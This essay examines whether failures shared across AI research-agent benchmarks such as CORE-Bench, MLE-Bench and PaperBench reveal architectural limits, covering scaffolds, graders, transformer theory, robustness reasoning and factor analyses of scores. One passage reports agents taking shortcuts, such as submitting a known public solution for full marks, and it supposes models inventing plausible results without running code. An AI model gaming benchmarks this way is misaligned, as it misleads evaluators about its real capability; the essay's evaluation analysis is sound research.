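# Do Shared Failures Across Research-Agent Benchmarks Show Architectural Limits in AI?

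## Research agents, their benchmarks and the meaning of an architectural limit

An AI research agent is a program that carries out scientific or technical research with little or no human help. It combines a large language model, which is a neural network trained to continue text, with ordinary software that lets the model run code, read files and search the web. Developers and academics compare these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of research tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. In some benchmarks, an agent must reproduce a published study from the study's code and data. In others, it enters data-analysis competitions, trains a small language model or tries to improve a machine-learning method.

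Agents often fail these tests, and often in similar ways. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent six days to answer the research question of each of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors graded the results and rejected both. When the team repeated one of the experiments with a different model and different software, nearly all the same faults recurred. Also in August 2026, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, ran eight agents on 100 tasks from published science. They found the same failure patterns in all eight and attributed them to the models rather than the software around them. One could go further and blame the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Whether that is justified depends on what goes into an agent's score and what one means by a limit.

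### From a task to a score

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) shows how all the parts work. Each task starts from the code and data of a published paper, and the team checked beforehand that the code runs. At the hardest level, the agent gets these files and a README but no installation recipe. It has to install the right software libraries, work out which command reproduces the result, run it, and search the output for the answers to questions, such as what accuracy a neural network reached after ten rounds of training. It then writes the answers to a file called report.json.

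The model cannot do any of this directly, because it produces only text. A second component, the scaffold, turns that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt from general instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. If the model replies with a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder, the scaffold executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model replies with a final message instead of a tool request. In a reproduction task, the agent might read the README, install a library, get an error about its version, install an older one, run the script, open the results and write the report.

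Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in and produce in one call. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill this window, and Codex then replaces the conversation with a shorter version. The scaffold therefore partly determines what information the model has late in a long run.

After a run, a grader scores the agent's output. Siegel and colleagues reproduced each paper by hand three times, and their grader accepts an answer if it falls within the range predicted from those three reproductions. The agent gets credit for a task only if every answer is right. The team also stopped any run that reached $4 of model use or two hours.

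*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) defines a scaffold as the prompts, tools and control logic that let a model solve such tasks. Others call this a harness, though "evaluation harness" usually means the separate software that runs the benchmark. A trajectory is the complete record of one run, with its messages, tool calls, code and files. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for developers, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating its model and scaffold together.

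*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026), a study of the data-retrieval benchmark ComtradeBench, writes the score of model m under scaffold c and grader j as S(m, c, j). The notation omits the tasks and the budget, so these must be held fixed or stated separately. A leaderboard usually lists S(m, c₀, j₀) for several models, using one scaffold c₀ and one grader j₀, and presents the differences as due to m.

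That reading assumes that the choice of c₀ does not matter. Suppose model A beats model B by 20 points under one scaffold and by 5 under another. The 15-point difference between those gaps is an interaction, the part of a score that depends on the pairing of model and scaffold. Published comparisons often do not even hold c fixed. Kapoor and colleagues looked at earlier evaluations on nine benchmarks and found only two on which four or more of the models in their list had been run with the same scaffold. When the scaffolds differ, a reader is comparing S(m₁, c₁, j) with S(m₂, c₂, j) and cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the model and how much from the scaffold.

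### Where a failure can originate

When an agent reports a wrong number, four of the possible causes lie in the model. The first is the architecture, the design of the network as distinct from the values of its weights. For example, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) collects theorems which imply that a transformer that stores every number with a fixed number of bits and answers immediately cannot correctly determine, for strings of every length, whether they contain more ones than zeros. The second is the training objective. A model that has learned only to predict the next word of existing text knows what a table of results tends to look like, and might write a plausible accuracy without running the script. The third is gaps in the training data, which could lead a model to call functions that do not exist in a rarely used library. The fourth is later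 fine-tuning, in which developers adjust a trained model using ratings of its answers. This could do harm if the raters preferred a confident report to an admission that the code never ran.

These last three examples are hypothetical, and real cases are hard to diagnose. Siegel and colleagues found in 2024 that agents did much better on papers with Python code than on papers in R, a language that statisticians favour. The team offered two reasons related to the tasks and the budget: R projects often bury their results in long PDF manuscripts, and R packages can take much longer to install. Scarce R code in the training data also seems an obvious explanation.

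Outside the model, examples are plentiful:

- Inference budget: in a rerun of CORE-Bench tasks by Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 diagnosed a software fault, worked around it and computed the right value, but the 45-minute limit expired before the answer reached the grader.
- Scaffold: one agent that Siegel and colleagues tested had a tool for running commands that could not handle environment variables, the named settings on which many commands rely.
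- Tasks: Anthropic cites an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, which showed that a task could require a script without stating where to save it while the tests looked in one particular place.
- Grader: ComtradeBench's original grader gave a set of invented records 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct ones.

A failure can also have more than one origin. In one of the runs that Nadgir and colleagues inspected, the links to a paper's data pointed to a folder that did not exist. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 left the links as they were, searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a figure from the wrong experimental condition. Opus 4.6, using the same scaffold, found misdirected links on the same task, recreated them and passed. GPT-5.4 would probably have avoided its failure if the links had worked or if it had responded differently to broken ones. Asking which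 changes would remove a failure is therefore more useful than looking for a single cause, and the definitions of the two kinds of limit are based on that question.

### Architectural limits and model-level deficits

An architectural limit, in the strict sense, is a failure that no training of a given architecture would remove under a stated way of running it. Formally, a class of networks A, run in a way r, has an architectural limit on a task T if it fails T for every possible setting w of its weights. Testing such a claim requires first specifying the architecture, the way of running it, the task and what counts as failure.

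The term "transformer" is too broad to specify a single class of networks. The theorems in Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey depend on the type of attention (the mechanism that combines information from different positions in the text), a fixed number of layers and the number of bits in each calculation. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) separates expressivity results, which hold for a whole class of networks regardless of training, from capacity results, which concern networks of a particular depth and width. If a network fails because it has too few layers, a deeper transformer may succeed, so the failure does not show a limit of transformers in general.

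How a model is run can matter even more. Under the usual assumptions about precision, a transformer that answers immediately can recognise only patterns that circuits of a fixed depth can detect. But one standard variant can solve every yes-or-no problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time if it first writes out intermediate steps, known as chain-of-thought, and the number of steps can grow as a polynomial in the length of the input. Research agents write a lot of intermediate text and also run programs, so a theorem about immediate answers does not apply to them.

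Training can fail to teach a transformer a function that its architecture can compute. One example is PARITY, the function that determines whether a string contains an even number of ones. Weights that compute it exist, but training fails to find them. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in its model of a transformer, the weights for such functions fill a region of zero volume, which a random starting point almost surely misses. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, also distinguishes between whether a solution exists and whether standard training can reach it. Under the strict definition of an architectural limit, training includes any procedure that could produce a set of weights, even setting them by hand, so PARITY is not an architectural limit. It is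 a limit of the architecture combined with the usual way of training it. The two kinds of limit may look identical to someone using the model today, but a new training method could overcome the PARITY limit, while only a new network or a new way of running it could overcome an architectural one.

A claim about an architectural limit should also state the input length it covers. Kövér and colleagues found that transformers reliably learn to tell whether ones outnumber zeros, the function that the fixed-precision theorem rules out. The two results are consistent because the theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length, while every experiment and benchmark has a maximum input length.

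A model-level deficit is a failure that persists in a given model when the scaffold, the grader and the tasks change, whatever its cause inside the model. This is a much weaker claim than an architectural limit, which must hold for every possible setting of the weights. No amount of evidence for model-level deficits can establish an architectural limit, because a comparison of eight models tests only eight settings out of an immense number.

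Fei and colleagues make the weaker claim. They locate the deficit "at the model level" because the same patterns recur across eight pairings of model and scaffold, and they leave open whether a better scaffold could make up for it. Even this claim goes somewhat beyond what their design can show, because six of the models ran under Claude Code, one under Codex and one under Gemini CLI, and none ran under two scaffolds. The recurrence across models is evidence for the claim, but it does not show that any one model would still fail in the same ways under a different scaffold. The repeat run by Kirgis and colleagues has a similar gap, since it changed model and scaffold together.

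Claims about architecture are harder to interpret because some authors use the word to mean the agent's software. Siegel and colleagues label a results column "Agent Architecture" and list two scaffolds under it, and Anthropic uses "agent architectures" in the same sense. A failure described as "architectural" in such a text may be fixable with only a rewritten prompt or a better tool.

Developers also rarely publish the architectures of closed models, which customers can use only through the company's own service. Kolaitis and Sengupta class GPT, Claude and Gemini together as decoders, transformers that generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but that label omits most of the details a theorem needs. Outsiders also cannot always be sure which network they are testing. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers swap a model's weights without notice, and that services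 which resell access may offer versions with different numerical precision under one name. Precision is one of the quantities that define the class A. Saying that closed models have "the same architecture" is therefore often an assumption, and an author who relies on it should say so.

### Three kinds of agreement

"The benchmarks agree" can also mean three different things. Benchmarks agree in level when models get similar scores on them, in ranking when the models rank in the same order on each, and in failure pattern when the models make the same kinds of error. The invented percentages below show that any one kind of agreement can occur without the other two.

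| | Benchmark P | Benchmark Q | Benchmark R | Benchmark S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62 | 32 | 58 | 28 |
| Model B | 60 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Model C | 58 | 28 | 62 | 32 |
| Commonest error | failed installation | misread figure | misread figure | failed installation |

P and Q agree only in ranking. A leads and C trails on both, but the scores are 30 points apart and the errors differ. P and R agree only in level, since their scores are close but the order is reversed. P and S share only the failed installations. With real data, a two-point gap would mean little on a small benchmark. For example, on the 39 tasks that Nadgir and colleagues used, a score of 82.1% has a 95% confidence interval from 67.3% to 91.0%.

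The same distinctions apply to different agents on a single benchmark. On *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover known findings, four agents scored between 31.9 and 46.7 out of 100, but they made each type of error in similar proportions, with poor research planning and faulty conclusions prominent in each. Nadgir and colleagues instead found equal scores with different failures. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% on 39 tasks with each of two scaffolds. Each run failed seven tasks, but only one task was failed in both, so the outcomes differed on 12. The runs also used different reasoning settings, so the scaffold may not account for the whole difference.

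## When agreement between benchmarks counts as evidence

Suppose a model scores low on five benchmarks. The usual argument for blaming the model is that five separate tests are unlikely to go wrong in the same way. Philosophers of science call this a robustness argument. Their standard example is the physicist Jean Perrin, who compared measurements of Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance. The measurements relied on very different phenomena, yet they agreed. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, quote the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who thought such agreement would be miraculous if matter were not made of molecules and atoms.

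In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, Wimsatt (1981) considers m independent ways of reaching a conclusion, each of which fails with probability p. The probability that all of them fail is pᵐ. If each of five independent tests has a 30% chance of being wrong, all five are wrong about once in 400 cases.

Psychologists already used this idea to judge tests. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, distinguish reliability, which is agreement between very similar ways of measuring something, from validity, which requires agreement between very different ways. If an agent fails the same benchmark twice, the result is reliable, but only a different kind of test can help show whether the benchmark measures research ability.

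Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applies the argument to language models. Single benchmarks have known faults, such as wrong answer keys and questions that leaked into the training data, but by the law of large numbers, using many benchmarks should improve the estimate of a model's ability. This works for faults that vary from one benchmark to the next, but adding benchmarks does not average out a fault they all share.

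### Five low scores, with and without a shared artefact

A numerical example shows how much a fault shared by the benchmarks matters. Suppose the probability that a model has some limit is 0.2 before testing. A low score has probability 0.95 if the limit exists and 0.3 if it does not, since a benchmark can produce low scores for other reasons. The model scores low on all five benchmarks.

If the benchmarks are independent, the probability of five low scores is 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774 with the limit and 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024 without it. Bayes' theorem then gives

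0.2 × 0.774 / (0.2 × 0.774 + 0.8 × 0.0024) ≈ 0.99.

Now add a 0.3 chance that some shared artefact, such as a scaffold that cuts off long outputs, forces every score low whether or not the limit exists. Five low scores now have probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.774 ≈ 0.842 with the limit and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.0024 ≈ 0.302 without it. The same calculation gives

0.2 × 0.842 / (0.2 × 0.842 + 0.8 × 0.302) ≈ 0.41.

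With the same five scores, the limit has gone from nearly certain to less likely than not. The scores now mostly support the other explanation, raising the probability of the artefact from 0.3 to 0.73.

Running more benchmarks of the same kind adds little evidence for a limit. When the artefact is possible, the first low score raises the probability of a limit from 0.2 to 0.32, and the next four add only 0.09. The fifth lowers it slightly, from 0.416 to 0.411, because a model with the limit still has a 5% chance of avoiding a low score on each benchmark, so the artefact starts to become a better explanation for an unbroken run of low scores. Under these assumptions, no number of low scores could raise the probability of a limit above 0.45. Checking for the artefact helps much more. If inspecting the scaffold and the grader reduced the artefact's probability from 0.3 to 0.05, the same five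 scores would put the probability of a limit at 0.79. Reducing the artefact's probability to 0.01 would put it at 0.94.

"Limit" in this example could mean a model-level deficit of any origin. Agreement between benchmarks cannot show whether the deficit is architectural or comes from training if both hypotheses predict low scores equally strongly, because the scores then leave the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. Someone who thought beforehand that one deficit in ten was architectural should still think so after five or even fifty low scores.

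### What "independent" has to mean

Stegenga and Menon find two ideas of independence in the literature. The first, which they call ontic independence, means that two methods rely on different materials, assumptions or theories. The second is probabilistic and means that, once we know whether the hypothesis is true, learning the result of one method does not change the probability of the other's result. They draw these relations as networks of probabilities, an approach they credit to the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. In one of Bovens and Hartmann's examples, a blood infection causes both internal bleeding and inflamed lymph tissue. The two symptoms tend to occur together, but in a patient known to have the infection, finding one does not make the other more likely.

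In symbols, with H for the hypothesis and E₁ and E₂ for the two results, the condition is

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H),

and the same must hold when H is false. Each result has a likelihood ratio, its probability if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. When the condition holds, one can multiply the ratios. In the example above, each low score has a ratio of 0.95/0.3 ≈ 3.2, and five of them multiply to about 318. The shared artefact breaks the condition, and the combined ratio falls to 2.8, less than that of a single benchmark free of the artefact.

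Benchmark scores can correlate strongly and still be independent evidence about an ability, provided that the ability is the only reason they correlate. To check for independence, Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, suggest asking whether learning one result would change your prediction of the other if you already knew the truth about the quantity of interest. For example, if you knew that a model could plan experiments well, but its low score on one planning benchmark still made you expect a low score on another because both use the same scaffold, the two scores would not be independent.

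Stegenga and Menon argue that using different equipment is not enough to make agreement count as evidence, though many philosophers have assumed it is. In the 1950s and 1960s, for example, biologists reported a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. They saw it under both electron and light microscopes, after preserving the cells in several ways, and apparently also in living bacteria that they had stained. Biochemists purified mesosomes and spent years looking for their function. Most scientists now think the structures were artefacts, partly because newer ways of preserving the cells gave different results. Using different microscopes did not protect the researchers from errors in preparing the samples.

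Using benchmarks from different research teams does not guarantee independent evidence either. Wimsatt describes twelve mathematical models of group selection, the idea that evolution can favour some groups over others. Biologists with opposing views built the models, yet almost all of them predicted that group selection would rarely matter. Michael Wade then ran experiments on flour beetles and found a strong effect. He identified five unrealistic assumptions that each weakened group selection in the models, and every model made at least three of them. Wimsatt blames habits of simplification common in the field. Benchmark designers also share habits, such as preferring tasks that a script can score in a few hours.

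Campbell and Fiske accept that no two tests are ever completely independent, but they treat independence as a matter of degree, so the requirement can still be met. Stegenga and Menon add that a shared assumption does harm only if it might be false. Two microscopes can both depend on the wave theory of light without weakening the evidence from their agreement, because nobody seriously doubts that theory. By the same reasoning, it hardly matters that most agent benchmarks run on Linux, but a shared grader is a real problem if nobody has compared it with expert marking.

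Climate science has the most developed debate about agreement between imperfect tools. In *When Climate Models Agree*, Wendy Parker (2011) examined whether agreement among present-day models makes a prediction about future climate likely to be true, should greatly increase scientists' confidence in it, or makes the evidence for it more secure. Parker concluded that none of these follows from the arguments considered. Dethier, another philosopher of science, replies that the problem is the reliance on agreement, not the models, which could be more informative if scientists used them in other ways. Benchmark researchers can act on that suggestion more easily than climate scientists because they can replace a grader or a scaffold and rerun the same tasks within days, while climate scientists can't check a prediction for the year 2100 until then.

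Schupbach, in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, objects to the probabilistic definition itself, arguing that it misses the kind of diversity that makes robust results convincing. Schupbach prefers an eliminative account, in which varied evidence is valuable because it rules out competing explanations. This account seems more useful for benchmarks. Annan and Hargreaves concede that "ignorance implies independence" on their subjective reading of probability, meaning that two results count as independent for a researcher who does not know how to predict one from the other. Someone who had never looked at the software behind five benchmarks could then treat them as five independent tests. Under the eliminative account, a researcher has to list rival explanations and then find a test on which they predict different results. For example, CORE-Bench at its hardest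 level makes the agent install its own libraries, while *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) sets up the libraries for every task in advance so that installation problems do not count against the agent. If an agent fails on both, failed installations are unlikely to be the common cause.

### How many benchmarks the agreement is worth

Partial dependence between benchmarks has a standard summary, the effective number. Suppose that each score is the model's true ability plus an error, that all errors have the same variance σ², and that any two errors have correlation ρ. The average of n such errors has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of k independent errors has variance σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent benchmarks that would be equally precise:

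k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Five benchmarks whose errors correlate at 0.6 provide as much evidence as about 1.5 independent benchmarks, or 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6). Twenty provide as much as about 1.6, and no number of them can provide more than about 1.7, or 1/0.6.

Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, made a similar calculation for 24 climate models. They compared each model's output with observations of 35 quantities, such as rainfall and cloud cover, and measured how alike the errors were. After they removed the error pattern common to all the models, the 24 models were equivalent to about 7.5 or 9 independent ones, depending on the method. When they left that pattern in, one of the methods gave only three to four. Their formulas differ from the one above, and one of them gives 2.0 instead of 1.5 for the five correlated benchmarks, so an effective number means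 little without its definition.

Annan and Hargreaves doubt that such numbers have a sound basis. If the climate models amounted to eight independent estimates, each equally likely to be too high or too low, all eight would fall on the same side of the truth only once in 128 cases. The models' range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, 2.1 to 4.4 °C, would then have a 99% probability of containing the true value. Annan and Hargreaves consider that probability far too high for models that share so many limitations.

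Their objection applies at least as strongly to benchmarks. The ρ in the formula is the correlation between errors, which nobody observes directly. Scores also correlate because benchmarks measure the same ability, so correlations between real scores are not a direct substitute for ρ. A shared artefact can also leave those correlations unchanged. For example, if a faulty scaffold takes 20 points off every model on every benchmark, the ranking of the models and all the correlations between benchmarks stay the same.

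### Benchmarks on which the limit should not appear

Campbell and Fiske argue that tests of the same trait should agree, which they call convergent validity. They also require discriminant validity, which means that a test should not agree too closely with tests of other traits. To check both, they measure several traits with each of several methods and put all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

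In the invented example below, 40 models take four benchmarks. Two test experiment planning and two test debugging. For each ability, a program grades one benchmark after a two-hour run, and human experts grade the other after a two-day run. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, the correlations between two runs of the same benchmark.

| | Planning, program | Debugging, program | Planning, experts | Debugging, experts |
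|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, program | (0.90) | | | |
| Debugging, program | 0.45 | (0.88) | | |
| Planning, experts | 0.65 | 0.25 | (0.85) | |
| Debugging, experts | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.40 | (0.86) |

The two planning benchmarks correlate at 0.65 and the two debugging benchmarks at 0.62 despite the change of method, which is the convergent evidence. The discriminant evidence is that these correlations are higher than those between planning and debugging, whether the methods differ (0.25 and 0.22) or match (0.45 and 0.40). Campbell and Fiske also ask for the same pattern of relations between traits under every method, but checking that takes at least three traits. The table also shows the influence of the method, since planning and debugging correlate at 0.45 when a program grades both but at only 0.25 and 0.22 when the methods differ.

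Real data often look much worse. Campbell and Fiske reprint a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated one another and also took a word-association test. Ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.13 with the association test's measure of courtesy. Most of the agreement between the ratings came from the rating method, and someone who saw only the ratings could have mistaken it for a fact about the children's characters.

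A claim about a limit is about how high the scores are. Correlations do not show this, so testing such a claim requires applying the same design to the scores themselves. The next table gives invented scores for one model under three explanations of a low result on the first benchmark.

| Benchmark | Limit in planning | Artefact of the program-graded tests | General weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, program | 15 | 15 | 15 |
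| Planning, experts | 18 | 65 | 18 |
| Debugging, program | 70 | 16 | 17 |
| Debugging, experts | 66 | 68 | 20 |

Someone who runs only the two planning benchmarks can rule out the artefact but cannot tell a limit in planning from general weakness. Running the two debugging benchmarks as well distinguishes these explanations, although an artefact that affected all four benchmarks would still look like general weakness.

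Controls of this kind can be stronger evidence than many agreeing results. In the earlier example, there were five low scores and a 0.3 chance of a shared artefact. We can add a sixth benchmark that uses the same scaffold and grader but does not require the ability in question. We assume that, without the artefact, the model has a 0.7 chance of doing well on this benchmark, whether or not it has the limit. A good score would then rule out the artefact and raise the probability of the limit from 0.41 to 0.99, while a low score would reduce it to 0.28.

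The good score must be genuine, however. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that a score supports a claim about a capability only if success on the benchmark requires that capability. They examined 2,385 records of agent runs on 15 benchmarks and found many cases in which agents had used shortcuts. One agent, asked to construct an efficient sorting procedure, submitted the best known solution, which is public. It showed no sign of having searched for one, yet received full marks. Where a comparison was possible, shortcuts had inflated scores by 0.45 to 1.00. A control benchmark with such a shortcut could make a general weakness look like a specific limit. Conversely, a failure is evidence of a missing capability only if having that capability would have been enough to pass.

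Applying the design to agents also requires deciding what belongs to the ability and what belongs to the method. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a proposal to modernise the framework, lists ambiguous distinctions between traits and methods among the framework's persistent problems. Campbell and Fiske held that the distinction depends on the tester's purpose. A two-hour time limit is an artefact for a tester who wants to know whether a model can reason about an experiment, but a tester who wants to know whether it can manage a project should measure how well it uses that time. Two researchers could therefore agree on the results and disagree about whether they show a limit on the model's ability.

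### What six research-agent benchmarks have in common

The table below applies these ideas to six research-agent benchmarks as their designers first tested them, though later users have often used other scaffolds. It draws on comparisons by Garikaparthi and colleagues and by Kirgis and colleagues, and on the description of AARRI-Bench in *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026).

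| Benchmark | Source of tasks | Grader | Original scaffold | Limit per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | Published papers with code and data | Program | AutoGPT and a version adapted to the tasks | 2 hours, $4 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 Kaggle data-science competitions | Program | Mainly AIDE | 24 hours |
| RE-Bench | Seven hand-written engineering problems | Program | AIDE and Modular | 8 to 32 hours |
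| PaperBench | Published machine-learning papers | Language model with a rubric | BasicAgent | 12 hours |
| ResearchGym | Five conference papers from 2025, with the authors' method removed | Program | RG-Agent | 12 to 24 hours, $10 to $20 |
| AARRI-Bench | 82 tasks hand-written by researchers | Program | Claude Code, Hermes Agent and Mini-SWE-Agent | Set for each task |

The six benchmarks take their tasks from papers, competitions and the designers' own experience, and no scaffold appears in all of them. But MLE-Bench and RE-Bench both used AIDE, which writes many versions of a program and keeps improving the most promising ones. Low scores on both would be weaker evidence about a model than low scores on two benchmarks with unrelated scaffolds. Programs grade five of the six, so an agent that does sound work but saves it in the wrong place or format could lose credit on all five. A language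 model grades the sixth, PaperBench, and may misjudge good work.

The benchmarks' tasks also overlap. Three of the six benchmarks take their tasks from published papers, and all six consist of work that an agent can do entirely on a computer, most of it in machine learning. None could show that a failure extends to other work, such as designing a chemistry experiment. AARRI-Bench uses tasks chosen to be easy for people but likely to trip up agents, which makes low scores more probable whether or not a limit exists. In the Bayesian example, such selection would raise the figure of 0.3. If it rose to 0.6, the probability of a limit after five low scores from independent benchmarks would be 0.71 instead of 0.99.

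Agreement is stronger evidence when the studies share almost nothing in the table. The GPT-5 agent that Garikaparthi and colleagues tested on ResearchGym managed its time and resources poorly and was overconfident about weak hypotheses. In their six-day runs, Kirgis and colleagues found poor awareness of resources and an inability to abandon failing approaches. Those runs used Claude Opus 4.8 under a different scaffold, OpenClaw, on unpublished questions, with human experts as graders. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 allowance for model use unspent, so a tight spending limit cannot explain what went wrong. However, the agreement is in the pattern of failure, and each team chose its own categories for describing failures. "Poor resource management" is broad enough to cover both an agent that runs out of time and one that stops too early, and these failures could have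 quite different causes.

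## Statistical studies of correlated benchmark scores

Comparing failure patterns across benchmarks depends on how each team sorts its failures, but comparing model rankings requires only a table of scores. Several groups have built such tables, and scores on nearly every pair of benchmarks correlate positively. A model that does well in mathematics usually does well in coding and science too. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in human test scores and proposed that a single general ability, which he called g, explained it. Some researchers now speak of a general factor in AI models, and low scores across many benchmarks might seem to indicate a low value of that factor.

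### How one number can summarise many benchmarks

Principal component analysis replaces many scores with a few weighted sums. The analyst first rescales each benchmark's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so K benchmarks have a total variance of K. The first principal component is the weighted sum that varies most from model to model, among all sums whose squared weights add up to 1. The second varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each component's variance is its eigenvalue, and dividing the eigenvalue by K gives the component's share of the total variance.

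If every pair among K benchmarks correlates at r, the first eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is 1 + (K − 1)r. For ten benchmarks that correlate at 0.7, this is 7.3, so the first component explains 73% of the variance. If the ten were uncorrelated, each component would explain 10%. A large first component therefore adds little information beyond the fact that the average correlation is high.

Factor analysis starts from a model of where the scores come from. With a single factor g, the rescaled score of model i on benchmark j is

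yᵢⱼ = λⱼgᵢ + eᵢⱼ,

where the loading λⱼ states how strongly benchmark j depends on g, and e is everything peculiar to that benchmark, including noise. The e terms are uncorrelated between benchmarks, so g has to account for all the correlations. Two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, should correlate at 0.72. Factor analysts often report a factor's share of the common variance, the part that benchmarks have in common, which is not the same as a component's share of the total.

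Most of these studies use parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. The analyst generates random tables of the same size and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than nearly all the corresponding eigenvalues from the random tables.

### What the studies found

In late 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, published *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. This component analysis covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and fills in missing scores using the five most similar cases. The first component captured about half the variance, and all its weights were positive. The second was borderline significant, with positive weights for office tasks and operating a computer, and negative weights for understanding video and the hardest mathematics. A colleague of the author recognised it as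 the "Claudiness" of the title. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

In a separate study, Epoch AI took pairs of benchmarks from a set of 15 and calculated their rank correlations, which compare only the order of the models. Every pair it compared had at least five models in common. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

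Three studies from 2026 report an even more dominant first dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and kept one factor, on which every benchmark loaded above 0.76. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, of which 19 had results on all five core benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 snapshot of the company Artificial Analysis's leaderboard. The snapshot lists 421 configurations, each of which is one model under one reasoning setting, and 96 of them had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

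| Study | Complete data | Share of first component or factor | Share after removing the release-date trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | None (gaps filled) | About 50% of total variance | Not reported |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% of total variance | Not reported |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% of total variance | 77% of total variance |
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | 74.5% of common variance | 59.6% of common variance |

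These studies mostly measure how large the first dimension is. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, instead compared six accounts of the structure, using more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. One account assumes a separate, unrelated ability for each of the six benchmarks, and another assumes only a general ability. They preferred the bifactor model, in which each answer depends on a general factor and a second factor specific to its benchmark.

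The bifactor model reproduced the correlations with an error of 0.05 on a standard index, compared with 0.06 for a model with only the general ability and 0.09 for a model with unrelated abilities. It also predicted held-out answers better than the general-ability model. A more flexible version, in which the specific factors could correlate, fitted the correlations slightly better but predicted held-out answers much worse, which suggests it was fitting noise. When Hardy and colleagues shuffled the questions between benchmarks at random and refitted the models, the flexible ones still fitted well, so a good fit is weak evidence that a benchmark's name describes a real ability.

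Zhu's results show that a single factor can hide additional structure in benchmark scores. Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid professional work or multi-step use of tools, which makes them the closest in the set to research-agent benchmarks. Zhu tested in two ways whether these four "economic" benchmarks measure something distinct. In the structural test, Zhu removed the release-date trend and looked for a separate factor, but parallel analysis kept only one factor for all twelve benchmarks. In the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and estimated its scores from the other eleven. The plain average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. The gain was small, but its 95% interval excluded zero.

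Both results can be right, because a modest second dimension could fail the eigenvalue test and still improve predictions. With 96 rows, a second eigenvalue had to exceed 1.57 to stand out from random data, and the observed one was 0.91. The predictive result held for linear methods but reversed for methods based on decision trees, although those predicted less well overall. The three factors also helped to predict the other eight benchmarks, so the gain does not show a distinct economic ability. But "one factor" means only that no second factor was large enough to detect, so a specific weakness, for example in planning experiments, could exist undetected.

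### One deep ability or many paid-for ones

Epoch AI's component analysis describes two possible worlds that would produce a dominant first component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, each of which must be improved separately. Customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve them all.

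A single general ability and a set of unrelated abilities can produce much the same benchmark scores. Suppose that ten benchmarks each test a different, unrelated ability, and that three developers put three, two and one units of effort respectively into every ability. The first developer's model ranks first on all ten benchmarks and the third's ranks last, so the rank correlation between any two benchmarks is 1. If all ten benchmarks instead tested one ability, with values of three, two and one for the three models, the scores would be the same. The two explanations predict different scores only when a developer divides effort unevenly among the abilities.

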